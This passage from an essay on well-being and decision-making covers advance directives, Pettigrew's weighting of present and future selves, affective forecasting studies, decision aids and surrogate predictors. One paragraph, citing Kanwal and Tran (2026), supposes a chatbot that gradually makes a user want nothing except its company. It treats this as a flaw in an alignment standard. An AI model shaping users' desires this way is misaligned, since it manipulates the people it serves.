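Dworkin later argued that following the directive would also be in Margo's interests. As Carter explains, he distinguished experiential interests, in things we enjoy doing, from critical interests, in what makes a life better as a whole. He held that Margo still has critical interests, but that her last opinion about them is the one in the directive.

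The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Advance Care Planning*, she argues for limiting directives because people face barriers to making an informed choice, they are poor at predicting the quality of life with dementia, and following a directive could harm the person who now has it. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) adds that we have moral and legal duties to protect the interests of people with disabilities.

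Other critics deny that Margo has lost what Dworkin cares about. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that many people with dementia can still value things, not merely want them. Someone who values a thing thinks she is right to care about it, ties it to her self-worth, and cares about it for more than the experience it brings. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends some right to make present choices because having it gives patients a sense of liberty. Carter points out that Dworkin could dismiss Margo's present values as not really hers, much as we might dismiss what someone says under a hallucinogenic drug. But this reply assumes that a person's real values are the ones that fit a coherent life story, and illness and family tragedy disrupt most people's stories. Carter concludes that doctors should give Margo a painless treatment that would save her life.

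What the doctor should do depends largely on why Margo signed the directive. If she expected to be miserable, she was mistaken about a fact, and giving her the tablets is compatible with the aim behind her request. If she wrote that she would not want to live like this even if she were happy, she made no such mistake, and Dresser's point about poor predictions has less force. Dworkin may then be right that the doctor should follow the directive. But the doctor would be respecting Margo's right to decide rather than doing what is best for her, unless a person's preferences about her whole life settle what is good for her.

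### Asking to be held to a decision

Some people ask in advance for help in resisting a later want. Suppose a woman who has had several manic episodes asks her brother to keep her bank card during the next one, even if she begs for it. Dworkin discusses a similar case, in which a Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later pleads for one, and then does plead. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood if he is in his right mind when he pleads, although he will be appalled tomorrow that they did. If he is temporarily deranged and would be appalled at the transfusion once he recovered, Dworkin thinks they should withhold it.

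Dworkin explains the difference between the two cases by arguing that a person in his right mind can change his decision, while a deranged person has lost the capacity to do so. Regret can't explain it, because the man will regret the transfusion in both cases. By Dworkin's test, the brother should keep the card if mania has taken away his sister's ability to weigh the decision, and return it if she is well and has changed her mind about the arrangement.

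The test is less helpful with a gambler who is lucid but desperate to bet. Pettigrew compares two dying people who ask for a priest. Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, asks out of terror. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed and that terror is interfering with his ability to act on them. Brenda was also an atheist, but she found God after standing day after day in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and was then fatally injured in a car crash on her way home. Her request expresses what she now values. A gambler who wants his card back and hates wanting it is like Bill. One who has calmly decided over several months that he enjoys a weekly bet is more like Brenda, and whoever holds his card should return it.

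Parfit described a longer commitment, which Pettigrew retells. Pyotr, a young socialist count, arranges for his future estates to go to the peasants who farm them. He makes his wife Anna promise not to cancel the arrangement, even if he asks her to when he is older. Years later, he is no longer a socialist and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thought she should refuse, because the older man is in an important sense not the person she made the promise to.

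Sympathy for the peasants may largely explain why people side with the younger Pyotr. If he had been miserly when young and made Anna promise never to let him give the land away, and he later became generous, few people would want her to hold him to it. An earlier decision shouldn't override a later one just because it came first. There is a stronger case for following the earlier wishes of the woman with mania, because she will probably be grateful when she recovers and ask for the same help next time. She should still specify in her request how her brother will recognise an episode, how long he may keep the card, and how she can cancel the arrangement while she is well.

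### Choices a person cannot evaluate beforehand

In these cases, the person knows at least roughly what she is asking for. The philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices where the person can't know. In *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul, 2014), a reader has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and love it, but they tell her she has to be a vampire to know what it is like. Their advice is hard to use because they now have vampires' preferences.

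According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, a transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changes her core preferences or goals. Tasting a durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia, usually does only the first. Someone who has never tried durian can't say whether she prefers its taste to pineapple's, but she can toss a coin to choose between them for breakfast because little is at stake. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that having a first child does both. A cochlear implant may also do both for a man deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and doesn't know what hearing would be like.

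Paul accepts that other people's experience is informative, and that someone could decide by looking at how people in general respond. But she finds this unsatisfying, because the person choosing wants to know what the life would be like for them. Paul proposes that people choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become.

*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that new experiences resemble familiar ones, often closely enough for us to estimate how much we would like them. Someone who can't bear strong cheese can make a reasonable guess about durian. The reply is less helpful when the experience would also change what someone values. Even a perfect description of parenthood wouldn't tell a woman whether to judge it by the values she has now or by those it would give her. Curiosity doesn't settle the question either. It may be a good reason to spend a year abroad, but it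 is a poor reason to have a child, who will need looking after whatever the parent discovers.

### Adding up present and later selves

Pettigrew struggled for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. Adopting would leave him less time for his friends, which he would dislike, but he had watched other people become parents and come to value time with their child more. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he proposes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. Each self scores the life it would be living. He multiplies each score by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the option with the highest total. If he is unsure what will happen, he averages over the possibilities using his present beliefs.

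Suppose a firm abroad offers the recruiter's client a job, and she gives her past selves no weight. Staying scores 10 for her present self and 6 for her later one, who would be tired of the town. Going scores 4 for her present self and 14 for the later one, who would have come to love her new life. If she gives her present self a weight of *w*, her later self has the rest:

Staying: 10*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 4*w*

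Going: 4*w* + 14(1 − *w*) = 14 − 10*w*

Going wins when *w*, the weight she gives her present self, is below 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, going wins by 9 to 8. If she gives her present self 70% of the weight, staying wins by 8.8 to 7.

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights, so the client sets them herself. He suggests that she give more weight to selves she is closely connected to through shared memories, shared values, or sacrifices one self made that benefited another. She need not weight all her selves equally, because doing so might make her feel alienated from her own decision. One drawback is that her present self decides how much her later self matters, and the later self cannot object. Letting the recruiter decide would be worse, because if he earned a commission only when she moved, he could get the answer he wanted by suggesting a weight of 50%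 instead of 60%.

The scores must also be on the same scale. Pettigrew compares combining scores on different scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. We can measure how strongly someone wants a thing by the risks she would take to get it, but this gives each self a separate scale. If the woman abroad scored everything twice as generously as she does now, her 14 would be worth only 7 on her present scale. Going would then be worth 7 − 3*w*, and would be the better option only if *w* were below 1/7.

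Pettigrew rejects the simple remedy of scoring each self's worst possible outcome as 0 and its best as 1. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his 0 and raises the scores of his other outcomes, so a lemon ice cream would supposedly become more valuable to him. Pettigrew would instead ask people to compare differences in value. The client might judge that her liking for life abroad would grow by as much as she now prefers her own flat to a shared one. Two suitable comparisons are enough to fix the scale. This seems reasonable for someone looking back on a change, but the client has to make the comparisons before she moves, when she may not know what her later self would be like.

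Describing outcomes in more detail can also change which option wins. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl called Sophie beats not adopting her by 2 to 1. If the description also says whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, and her parent's preferences on that point shift as he learns more about her, adopting loses by 1 to 0. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe each outcome in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves cares about.

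### Goals that create their own approval

A person may come to approve of an outcome because it has changed what she wants. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined that he was married, devoted to his family and friends, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Because these are easy to get, more of his desires would be satisfied over his lifetime. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires, he should take the pill.

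John Rawls objected that such theories treat us as "bare persons", ready to give up any attachment for more satisfaction. One possible reply is that lives with such different desires can't be compared, but then we would have no reason to be sorry for a friend who swallowed the pill by accident.

Pettigrew's method doesn't automatically rule out the pill. Suppose Arneson's ordinary life scores 10 for both his present and his later self, while life on the pill scores 1 for his present self and 30 for his later self. The method favours the pill if his present self gets less than about 69% of the weight. If the later score were 300, the method would favour the pill whenever his present self got less than about 97%.

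Pettigrew answers this with a case about a pension. Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew suggests that Fernando give his later self less weight the further its values are from his own, so that extreme desires alone can't decide the choice. This would also rule out the pill, but only if the weight fell fast enough to offset the rising score.

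Another approach is to count the satisfaction of desires a person already has, but give no credit for creating new desires and satisfying them. Arneson would then have every reason to refuse the pill. But a teacher who awakened a love of music in a pupil would do the pupil no good, unless the music also satisfied a desire the pupil already had, such as a desire for pleasure. This seems too strict, because people acquire many of their best desires without first wanting to have them.

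We can't judge a choice only by whether the person will be glad of it afterwards. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have the other. She can therefore expect to be glad if she conceives now, but that is plainly a bad reason not to wait.

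Pettigrew finds two faults in this reasoning. It leaves out what Deborah wants now, and it compares the options only by the preferences she would have after choosing one of them. He illustrates the second fault with a choice between a bleak novel and a frothy one, where he has no preference beforehand. He will be glad he chose whichever he reads, but the bleak one will leave him miserable and the frothy one cheerful. Being glad he chose the bleak novel doesn't show that it was the better choice.

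The same problem affects standards for AI systems that may change what their users want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes several. A system meets one of them, reflective endorsement, if the user's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end, would stay below a set limit. Arneson's pill would meet this standard perfectly, and so would a chatbot that gradually made a user want nothing except its company.

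Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits. A system should not make the user's false beliefs worse or create lasting conflict among her wants. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It should also limit how far and how fast her preferences move away from what they would otherwise have become. The pill could stay within the first two limits, since Arneson knows exactly what it does and his few remaining desires may not conflict. It would break the last because it changes him so much at once. A version that worked over thirty years might change him slowly enough but still change him too much in total.

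Someone has to choose these limits and the starting point for measuring them, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices depend on values. They also warn that comparing a person with how she would have been without the system works badly if discrimination or addiction already shapes her wants. Her later approval of a change can't by itself show that the change was acceptable, because it comes from the preferences that the change produced.

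Later approval can still be evidence that a change was good for someone if they could have come to regret it. Some people who move abroad hate it and come home, so when others are glad they went, that is some evidence that the move was good for them. Nobody who took Arneson's pill would regret it, whatever they had lost, so their approval is not evidence that it was good for them. A prescriber should also ask the client how she feels now about the way she would change. She may welcome becoming more independent abroad but dislike the idea of caring less about her family.

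### What to write down

The recruiter should record what his client wants before she decides, because after she moves she will judge the decision by wants that the move helped to create.

| What to record | The recruiter's notes |
|---|---|
| What she wants now | More interesting work, without losing touch with her nephew |
| Whether this should bind her later | No. If she is unhappy abroad, she wants to be free to return |
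| What she expects to want later, and why | To care more about the work and less about her old town. This is a guess, based on two friends who moved |
| What the move itself might make her want | To stay near her new friends, even if the job disappoints her |
| What she would be sorry to stop wanting | To see her nephew often |
| How much weight she gives each self | 60% to the present one and 40% to the later one. She chose these figures herself |
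| What she can undo, and until when | She can let her flat for a year. Her employer will hold her job for six months |

With the scores used earlier, a weight of 60% favours staying by only 8.4 to 8. The scores are rough, so she shouldn't let such a small gap settle the decision. She could go for five months, while her old job is still open, and then compare the two lives again. The recruiter should write her new answers, with the date, beside the old ones and leave the old ones unchanged.

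## Predicting what a goal will do before recommending it

The recruiter has noted what his client wants now and what she expects to want after moving abroad, but he also needs to forecast how the move would affect her before he recommends anything. The job might be duller than it sounded, or as good as she hopes but leave her no time to make friends. So far he has only her own guess, which is based on two friends who moved.

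### A forecast for one client

The recruiter first asks her what success would look like, because "a better life" is too vague to predict. She says that in two years she would be running her own projects, know people well enough to ring them on a Sunday, and still be close to her nephew.

Then he works out what would happen if she pursued the goal fully, including effects she didn't mention in her request. People tend to picture the first steps, such as the flight and the new flat. But someone who puts interesting work first will keep taking the hardest projects, which would take up some of her evenings, and a firm that valued her might offer her another posting even further away.

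Next he asks whether the move would help or hinder each of her other aims, such as sleep, savings and time with her nephew. He also has to predict how her wants will change, and how she feels now can distort her own forecast. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) mention shoppers who have just eaten and underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. If the client makes her forecast on a day when her manager has insulted her, she may overestimate how much she will want to be somewhere else.

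Finally, he compares the move with her realistic alternatives and estimates the probabilities. Suppose three wants bear on the choice. The table shows how strong each want is and how likely each option is to fulfil it.

| Want | Strength | Move abroad | Keep present job | New job nearby |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interesting work | 8 | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Seeing her nephew often | 6 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
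| Living in another country | 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected total | | 9.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 |

To get each total, we multiply the strengths by the chances and add the results. For the move:

8(0.8) + 6(0.1) + 3(0.9) = 9.7

Subtracting points for frustrated wants, as a summative theory does, would double the gaps between the options without changing their order.

A recruiter who compared the move only with her present job would recommend it. A new job nearby would be better still, but she hasn't got one. If she turns down the offer abroad and has a chance *q* of finding such a job, her expected total is:

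10.2*q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 7 + 3.2*q*

This exceeds 9.7 only if *q* is above about 84%. She should therefore ask the foreign firm for another month, so she can look nearby without giving anything up.

The numbers are guesses, with each want counted as either fulfilled or not, but they still help show which guess matters most. If the chance of interesting work abroad were 50% instead of 80%, the total for moving would fall to 7.3, barely better than staying. The recruiter should therefore spend his time finding out what people in that office do all day.

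### What the forecast has to be about

On a preference-satisfaction account, the recruiter has to predict whether the client will get what she wants, whereas a hedonist adviser would need to predict how she will feel. A forecast of her mood would not be enough, because she might be cheerful on most days abroad and seldom think about her nephew, yet still want to watch him grow up and miss nearly all of it.

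A global version of the theory would require him to predict which life she prefers as a whole. An idealiser would also ask what she would want if she knew how everything would turn out, though no real forecast comes close to the perfect one Sidgwick imagined.

Feelings matter on all these views because most people want to feel well, and because someone's delight or disappointment is evidence of what she wanted. But psychologists who test people's forecasts have mostly tested forecasts of feelings, so anyone who uses their results to recommend a goal has to check each time whether those results also apply to wants.

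### How people misjudge their future feelings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide it into four predictions: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be and how long it will last.

People are generally good at predicting whether an event will make them feel good or bad. In one experiment, students competed for an imaginary date, and others predicted how they would feel if they won or lost. Every forecaster expected to be in a better mood after winning, and the winners were happier on average. People can usually predict which emotion they will feel, too. They know that a photograph of a snarling wolf will frighten them and that one of a filthy toilet will disgust them.

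People's predictions of their own reactions can go wrong when a situation is socially complicated. Researchers asked women how they would react if a job interviewer asked them sexually harassing questions, and the women expected to be angry. When an interviewer asked other women these questions in what they believed was a real interview, they mainly felt fear. The recruiter's client may likewise be sure that she would stand up to a bullying manager abroad, without considering how she would feel if her visa depended on him.

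The most common error is the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings. Students who lost a dating game felt better than forecasters had expected to feel if they lost. The forecasters also chose a larger dose of a supposedly mood-lifting herbal drug than the losers did, so the error affected their choices as well as their ratings.

Wilson and Gilbert's explanation has two main parts. People concentrate on the event they are imagining and forget everything else that will be going on, which psychologists call focalism. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will get used to the event.

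Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) studied forecasts of happiness among Harvard students, whose housing was a good test case because a lottery decided where they lived. The students predicted that a year later they would be much happier in desirable houses than in undesirable ones. When the year had passed, students in the two kinds of house were about equally happy. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) put the gap between forecast and experience at about one standard deviation, a large difference, in each of the paper's two studies.

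According to The Harvard Crimson (2010), first-year students said that social life, community and relationships with roommates would matter most to their happiness. But just before they learned which house they would live in, they put much more emphasis on the buildings. They based their forecasts on what differed most visibly between houses, even though they knew what mattered.

Harvard Open Data Project's *Why the Harvard Housing Lottery Might Not Be Random* mentions a 2015 survey in which students in the unpopular houses were generally more satisfied with their houses than students in the popular ones. This later evidence from the same university fits the original result but does not replicate it, because nobody compared the students' satisfaction with their own earlier forecasts.

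David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found a similar pattern in 1998, when they surveyed nearly 2,000 students in Southern California and the Midwest. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life, and others predicted how a student like themselves in one of the two regions would rate it. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but those making predictions in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied, largely because of the climate. This is only indirect evidence about moving, because the researchers didn't follow anyone who moved. A Midwesterner who leaves because they hate the cold might gain more than the average suggests.

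Home buyers are a closer parallel to the client's decision. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared people's predictions of their life satisfaction in five years' time with what they later reported. Buyers were more satisfied after moving into their own home, but the long-term gain was smaller than they had predicted. The abstract limits the finding to people for whom buying the home was a main reason for moving. People can therefore overestimate how much a goal will benefit them and still be right that it will.

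### Dialysis, mood and wants

In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues studied a much more serious change, going on haemodialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. They gave handheld computers to 49 haemodialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar backgrounds. For a week, participants used them to report their mood when prompted at intervals through the day. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy group, although healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would make them much less happy.

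With 49 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in mood, and patients who felt too ill or too miserable to carry the device may not have volunteered. But even if the two groups' moods were the same, kidney failure could still have left the patients much worse off. Someone whose mood has recovered may still want to travel without planning around a clinic, eat what she likes and have her afternoons free. On a preference account these are losses, and a doctor should include them in the forecast. Hedonists can say that the healthy people were mistaken about how bad dialysis is, but preference theorists can say only that they were mistaken about how it feels from day to day.

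Prescribers can also rely too much on people's ability to adapt. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) warns that people underestimate the importance of problems that are hard to imagine and hard to get used to, and names mental illness and chronic pain as the most likely examples. If the job abroad involved constant back pain, the client would be wrong to assume she would stop noticing it.

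### What were people predicting?

Most studies that find an impact bias use the same procedure. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. After the event, they ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people misunderstand the first question and predict how they will feel when thinking about the event.

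They tested this before the 2008 American presidential election with 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel *about* his winning. The wording made no difference. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, and McCain's predicted about 3.

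After Obama won, students who reported how they felt in general had less extreme feelings than they had predicted, especially McCain's supporters. Students who reported how they felt about the result had predicted their feelings well. Obama's supporters were slightly happier about it than they had expected, and McCain's were about as unhappy as predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for feelings in general. The 0.89 overstates how well students predicted their feelings, because it combines both sides' supporters, and almost anyone could have predicted which side would be pleased.

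In a follow-up by Levine and colleagues with 200 students, between 75% and 81% of those asked how they would feel in general thought the question was about the election result. In a third study, some students first predicted how they would feel about an exam grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, and then predicted their overall mood. This made the general question clearer and the forecasts more moderate. These students expected a happiness of 7.4 after a better grade than they were hoping for, compared with 8.4 among those who answered only the usual question.

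Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies covering 9,870 participants. The size of the overestimate depended on what researchers had asked people to report, and when.

| What people reported | When | Average overestimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---:|
| Feelings in general | After a delay | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 |
| Feelings in general | Immediately | 0.16 |
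| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 |

Wilson and Gilbert argued in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis omitted many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies badly, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. After recoding several studies, they raised the last figure in the table from −0.01 to 0.50.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected the recoding and ran a new experiment on timing. People who had read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.9 on a 9-point scale. Others read the article and reported how they felt. Those who reported immediately averaged 4.3, which was not significantly lower than the prediction. Those who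 first answered two questions about how well the article was written averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9. Even a short distraction can therefore make an accurate forecast look exaggerated.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood. They disagree mainly about whether people also overestimate how they will feel when thinking about the event. Later work by Lench, Levine and colleagues supports Levine's side. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (2019), they studied 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the intensity of their feelings about the event more accurately than how often they would have those feelings or how their mood would change. Their overestimate of the effect on mood grew over time.

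This distinction matters especially on a preference account. The client may say that she would be heartbroken to miss her nephew's childhood. She is probably wrong if she means that she would be sad all day, but she may well be right if she means that it would hurt whenever she thought about it. The strength of that feeling is good evidence of how much she wants to be there. A prescriber who has read about the impact bias could easily dismiss her remark as a forecasting error when it is an accurate report of what she cares about.

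People seem to rely most on the forecasts they make best. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and Lench, 2023) studied 178 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital programmes where they hoped to train. The students said they had relied more on how intensely happy or unhappy they expected to feel than on how often or how long they would feel that way, and they were also better at predicting intensity. But Carlson and colleagues tested these forecasts on a single evening in the week after the students learned where they were going. Training lasts three to seven years, and the paper cites evidence that life satisfaction depends more on how often people feel happy than on how intensely. A student could therefore correctly predict her joy at getting into a famous hospital and still be less satisfied there than she would have been elsewhere.

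People are often better at predicting how they will feel in ordinary life. Moeck and colleagues, in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, had 209 people predict their feelings for the coming week and for each following day, and report how they felt nine times a day. In a second study, 69 people predicted how they would feel about an unpleasant event that day. Participants could tell which days and events would make them feel better or worse than usual, and their errors about how much were small. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that some studies have found accurate forecasts and others have found that people underestimate their feelings, so a prescriber can't assume that every prediction a client makes is exaggerated.

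*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* reanalysed existing studies and found no systematic difference in accuracy between forecasts about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, and forecasts about other experiences.

### Asking someone who has been there

The client could ask someone who lives abroad what it is like instead of imagining it. Ding's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness* describes two experiments in which Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this approach with Harvard undergraduates in 2009. In one of them, a woman went on a five-minute speed date with a man and rated how much she enjoyed it. A second woman then predicted how much she would enjoy meeting him, based on either his photograph and profile or only the first woman's rating. The women who saw only the rating made errors about half as large as those who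 saw the photograph and profile, though most of the women thought the profile would be the better guide.

The rating worked partly because the two women were similar and met the same man in the same circumstances. The client's two friends may have moved in different circumstances, such as to another city, with a partner, ten years ago. The client is also more likely to hear from people who enjoyed moving, because those who hated it may have come home and stopped talking about it. The recruiter should therefore look for people who took similar jobs in the same office, including some who left, and ask them about last week, because someone asked about the whole experience may describe the story she now tells about it.

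### A client who expects an 8

Suppose the client rates her life 6.5 out of 10 and expects it to be 8 after the move. People who made a similar move rate their lives 6 on average. If the recruiter gives her forecast a weight of 0.3 and their experience a weight of 0.7, he gets:

0.3(8) + 0.7(6) = 6.6

This is only 0.1 more than she has now. For any weight *w* on her forecast, the estimate is:

8*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 2*w*

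The gain disappears when *w* is 0.25, and below that the move makes her worse off. The recommendation depends on a weight the recruiter chose, so he needs a reason for that choice.

Levine and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which the average correlation between predicted and experienced emotion was 0.28. If predicted and experienced ratings vary by about the same amount, a person who predicts a rating 1 point higher than other people in her position do will end up about 0.28 points higher than them on average. That seems to justify giving the difference between her prediction and theirs a weight of about 0.3.

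But the correlation tells us how much to adjust for the difference between her forecast and *other people's forecasts*. The calculation above used the difference between her forecast and other people's results. This is legitimate only if the people who moved had expected a 6, and they were probably more hopeful than that. Suppose they had expected 7.5 on average. Her forecast is then only half a point higher than theirs:

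6 + 0.3(8 − 7.5) = 6.15

On this estimate, she would lose 0.35 points by moving. If the others had also expected an 8, her optimism wouldn't distinguish her from them, and the best estimate would be 6. The recruiter should therefore ask people who moved what they had expected, though they may not remember accurately.

How much weight her forecast deserves also depends on how well she knows what she is predicting. It deserves more weight than the average study participant's if she has spent three summers working in that city, and less if she has never been there and is relying on photographs.

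How she differs from the comparison group may matter more than the weight given to her forecast. Suppose the others rated their lives 5.5 before they moved, so that moving raised their ratings by half a point. The same change would bring her from 6.5 to 7. The next table combines that 7 with her own forecast, which again has a weight of 0.3.

| Others' rating before moving | Their change | Her rating after the same change | Combined with her forecast | Gain from 6.5 |
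|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.5 | +0.5 | 7.0 | 7.30 | +0.80 |
| 6.5 | −0.5 | 6.0 | 6.60 | +0.10 |
| 7.0 | −1.0 | 5.5 | 6.25 | −0.25 |

The people who moved rate their lives 6 in every row, yet the move looks excellent in the first row and bad in the last. This method itself assumes that moving changes everyone's rating by the same amount, but someone who started out miserable may have had more to gain.

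The client may also point to differences that she thinks will make things easier, such as speaking the language. The recruiter should check whether the people who spoke the language were happier than those who didn't, rather than accept or reject this on instinct. If they weren't, her fluency is no reason to raise the estimate, even if it will be useful at the bank.

He must also ask what would happen if she stayed, because her rating may not remain at 6.5. If her employer is about to close her office and she would probably fall to 6.2, a forecast of 6.6 is a gain of 0.4. Since life satisfaction is an imperfect guide to whether someone has the life she wants, he should consider this estimate alongside the earlier table of her wants. When the ratings are nearly equal, how often she will see her nephew may well decide the matter.

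### Tossing a coin

Comparing people who moved with people who stayed can mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem by inviting people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a coin on a website. Heads meant they should make the change they were considering, and tails meant they shouldn't. People tossed more than 20,000 coins over decisions ranging from dyeing their hair to leaving a job or a partner. Levitt later asked them what they had done and how happy they were, and published the results in 2021.

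Many people ignored the coin, but those who got heads were more likely to make the change. On important decisions, they were also happier six months later than people who got tails. The instructions were assigned at random, so it is hard to attribute the difference to happier or bolder people being more likely to change their lives.

However, the participants were volunteers who had sought out the website, were undecided enough to use it, and were willing to let a coin influence a major decision. The result applies most directly to those whom the coin swayed, and it is weak evidence about someone who has good reasons to stay. Some participants never answered the later questions, and those who did may have had better news to report. Levitt tried to check the answers by asking participants' friends, but a friend may share the participant's enthusiasm.

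The client with a forecast gain of 0.1 may be a little like these people. If she is still evenly divided after comparing the options carefully, Levitt's results are a reason not to assume that staying is the safe choice, though they don't justify telling a contented person to resign.

### Decision aids

Patients often have to choose between treatments with different risks and benefits. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options, gives the chance of each outcome, and helps patients consider which outcomes matter most to them. A man with early prostate cancer, for example, might compare the chance that surgery would prolong his life with the chance that it would leave him incontinent.

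Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials of decision aids, with 107,698 participants, for Cochrane in 2024. Compared with people who received usual care, those who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests. They were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, in the 21 trials that measured this.

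The aids made no clear difference to regret, but regret is an odd way to judge a forecast. A patient may regret a good choice because she was unlucky, or feel no regret about a bad one because she never finds out what she missed. The larger limitation is that a choice can only be matched to the values a patient reports at the time. A man may know that 20 men in 100 will have a certain side effect and still misjudge how much he would mind it. An aid works better if it also includes accounts from patients who had each outcome, roughly in proportion to how often each outcome occurs.

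The recruiter could make a one-page table with the options across the top and the client's aims down the side. In each cell he would write the probability that the option achieves the aim, and where he got the estimate.

### How well other people predict what she wants

When a patient is unconscious, a relative often has to say what she would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies that tested how accurately relatives and other representatives, called surrogates, predict patients' wishes. Patients said which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed her wishes with them.

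Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. But patients may answer differently a month later, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. Predicting what a patient would choose is also easier than predicting what would be good for her, because the researchers can check the prediction against her answer.

In 2000, William Smucker and colleagues reported that predicting that a patient wants what most patients want was about as accurate as asking the patient's chosen surrogate. Wendler and others have since proposed statistical predictors that would also use facts such as a patient's age and illness. These could help when a patient has no family, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which patients would get the wrong treatment.

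Suppose 70 out of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 30 would accept it. A model that always predicts refusal is right about the 70 and wrong about the 30. Relatives might be right about 50 of the patients who would refuse and 18 of those who would accept, for a total of 68. The model is right about more patients overall, but relatives are much more likely to be right about a patient whose wishes are unusual.

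Language models might reduce this problem by learning about the individual. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, which would be a language model trained on things the patient had written, such as emails and social media posts. In the same year, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model predict each person's answers to survey questions. The model predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

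That comparison properly allows for people's inconsistency. But survey questions about politics and family life differ greatly from a decision about a ventilator, and few people have discussed ventilators in their emails. A hospital that wanted to use a personalised predictor should first test it on patients who can still answer for themselves. It should report the results separately for patients with unusual wishes, because they have the most to gain or lose depending on whether the predictions reflect their own wishes or only appear to. Even a very accurate predictor would reproduce wishes that patients formed while healthy, before they had adapted to being ill.

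Unlike a surrogate for an unconscious patient, the recruiter can ask his client, and he should do so even when he thinks he knows what she would say.

### Showing her the result

Once he has a forecast, the recruiter can describe the predicted life to the client in detail and ask whether she still wants it. He might describe an ordinary Tuesday in February. She gets up at six, takes a crowded tram to an office where everyone else speaks quickly, solves a problem she finds absorbing, eats alone and rings her nephew, who is busy with his homework. If she says, "Yes, that sounds good", she wants the life itself, not just the idea of going. If she hesitates, he can ask which part bothers her. If it is eating alone, they can work out whether she could share a flat.

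Wilson and Gilbert report a finding that explains why the prescriber should choose a Tuesday. When people imagine a good day tomorrow, they include some drawbacks, such as having a chemistry test on the day they go out with friends. When they imagine a good day a year from now, they leave such drawbacks out, so he has to put them back. In another of their studies, college football fans made less exaggerated forecasts of how a game would affect them if they first wrote down how they would spend their time in the days after it. The client could fill in a week's diary for her life abroad, including chores such as laundry.

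A detailed picture can also mislead her. Every added detail makes the story more convincing and less likely to come true. If the absorbing problem, the friendly colleague and the flat near the river each have a 70% chance, and the three are independent, the chance of getting them all is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

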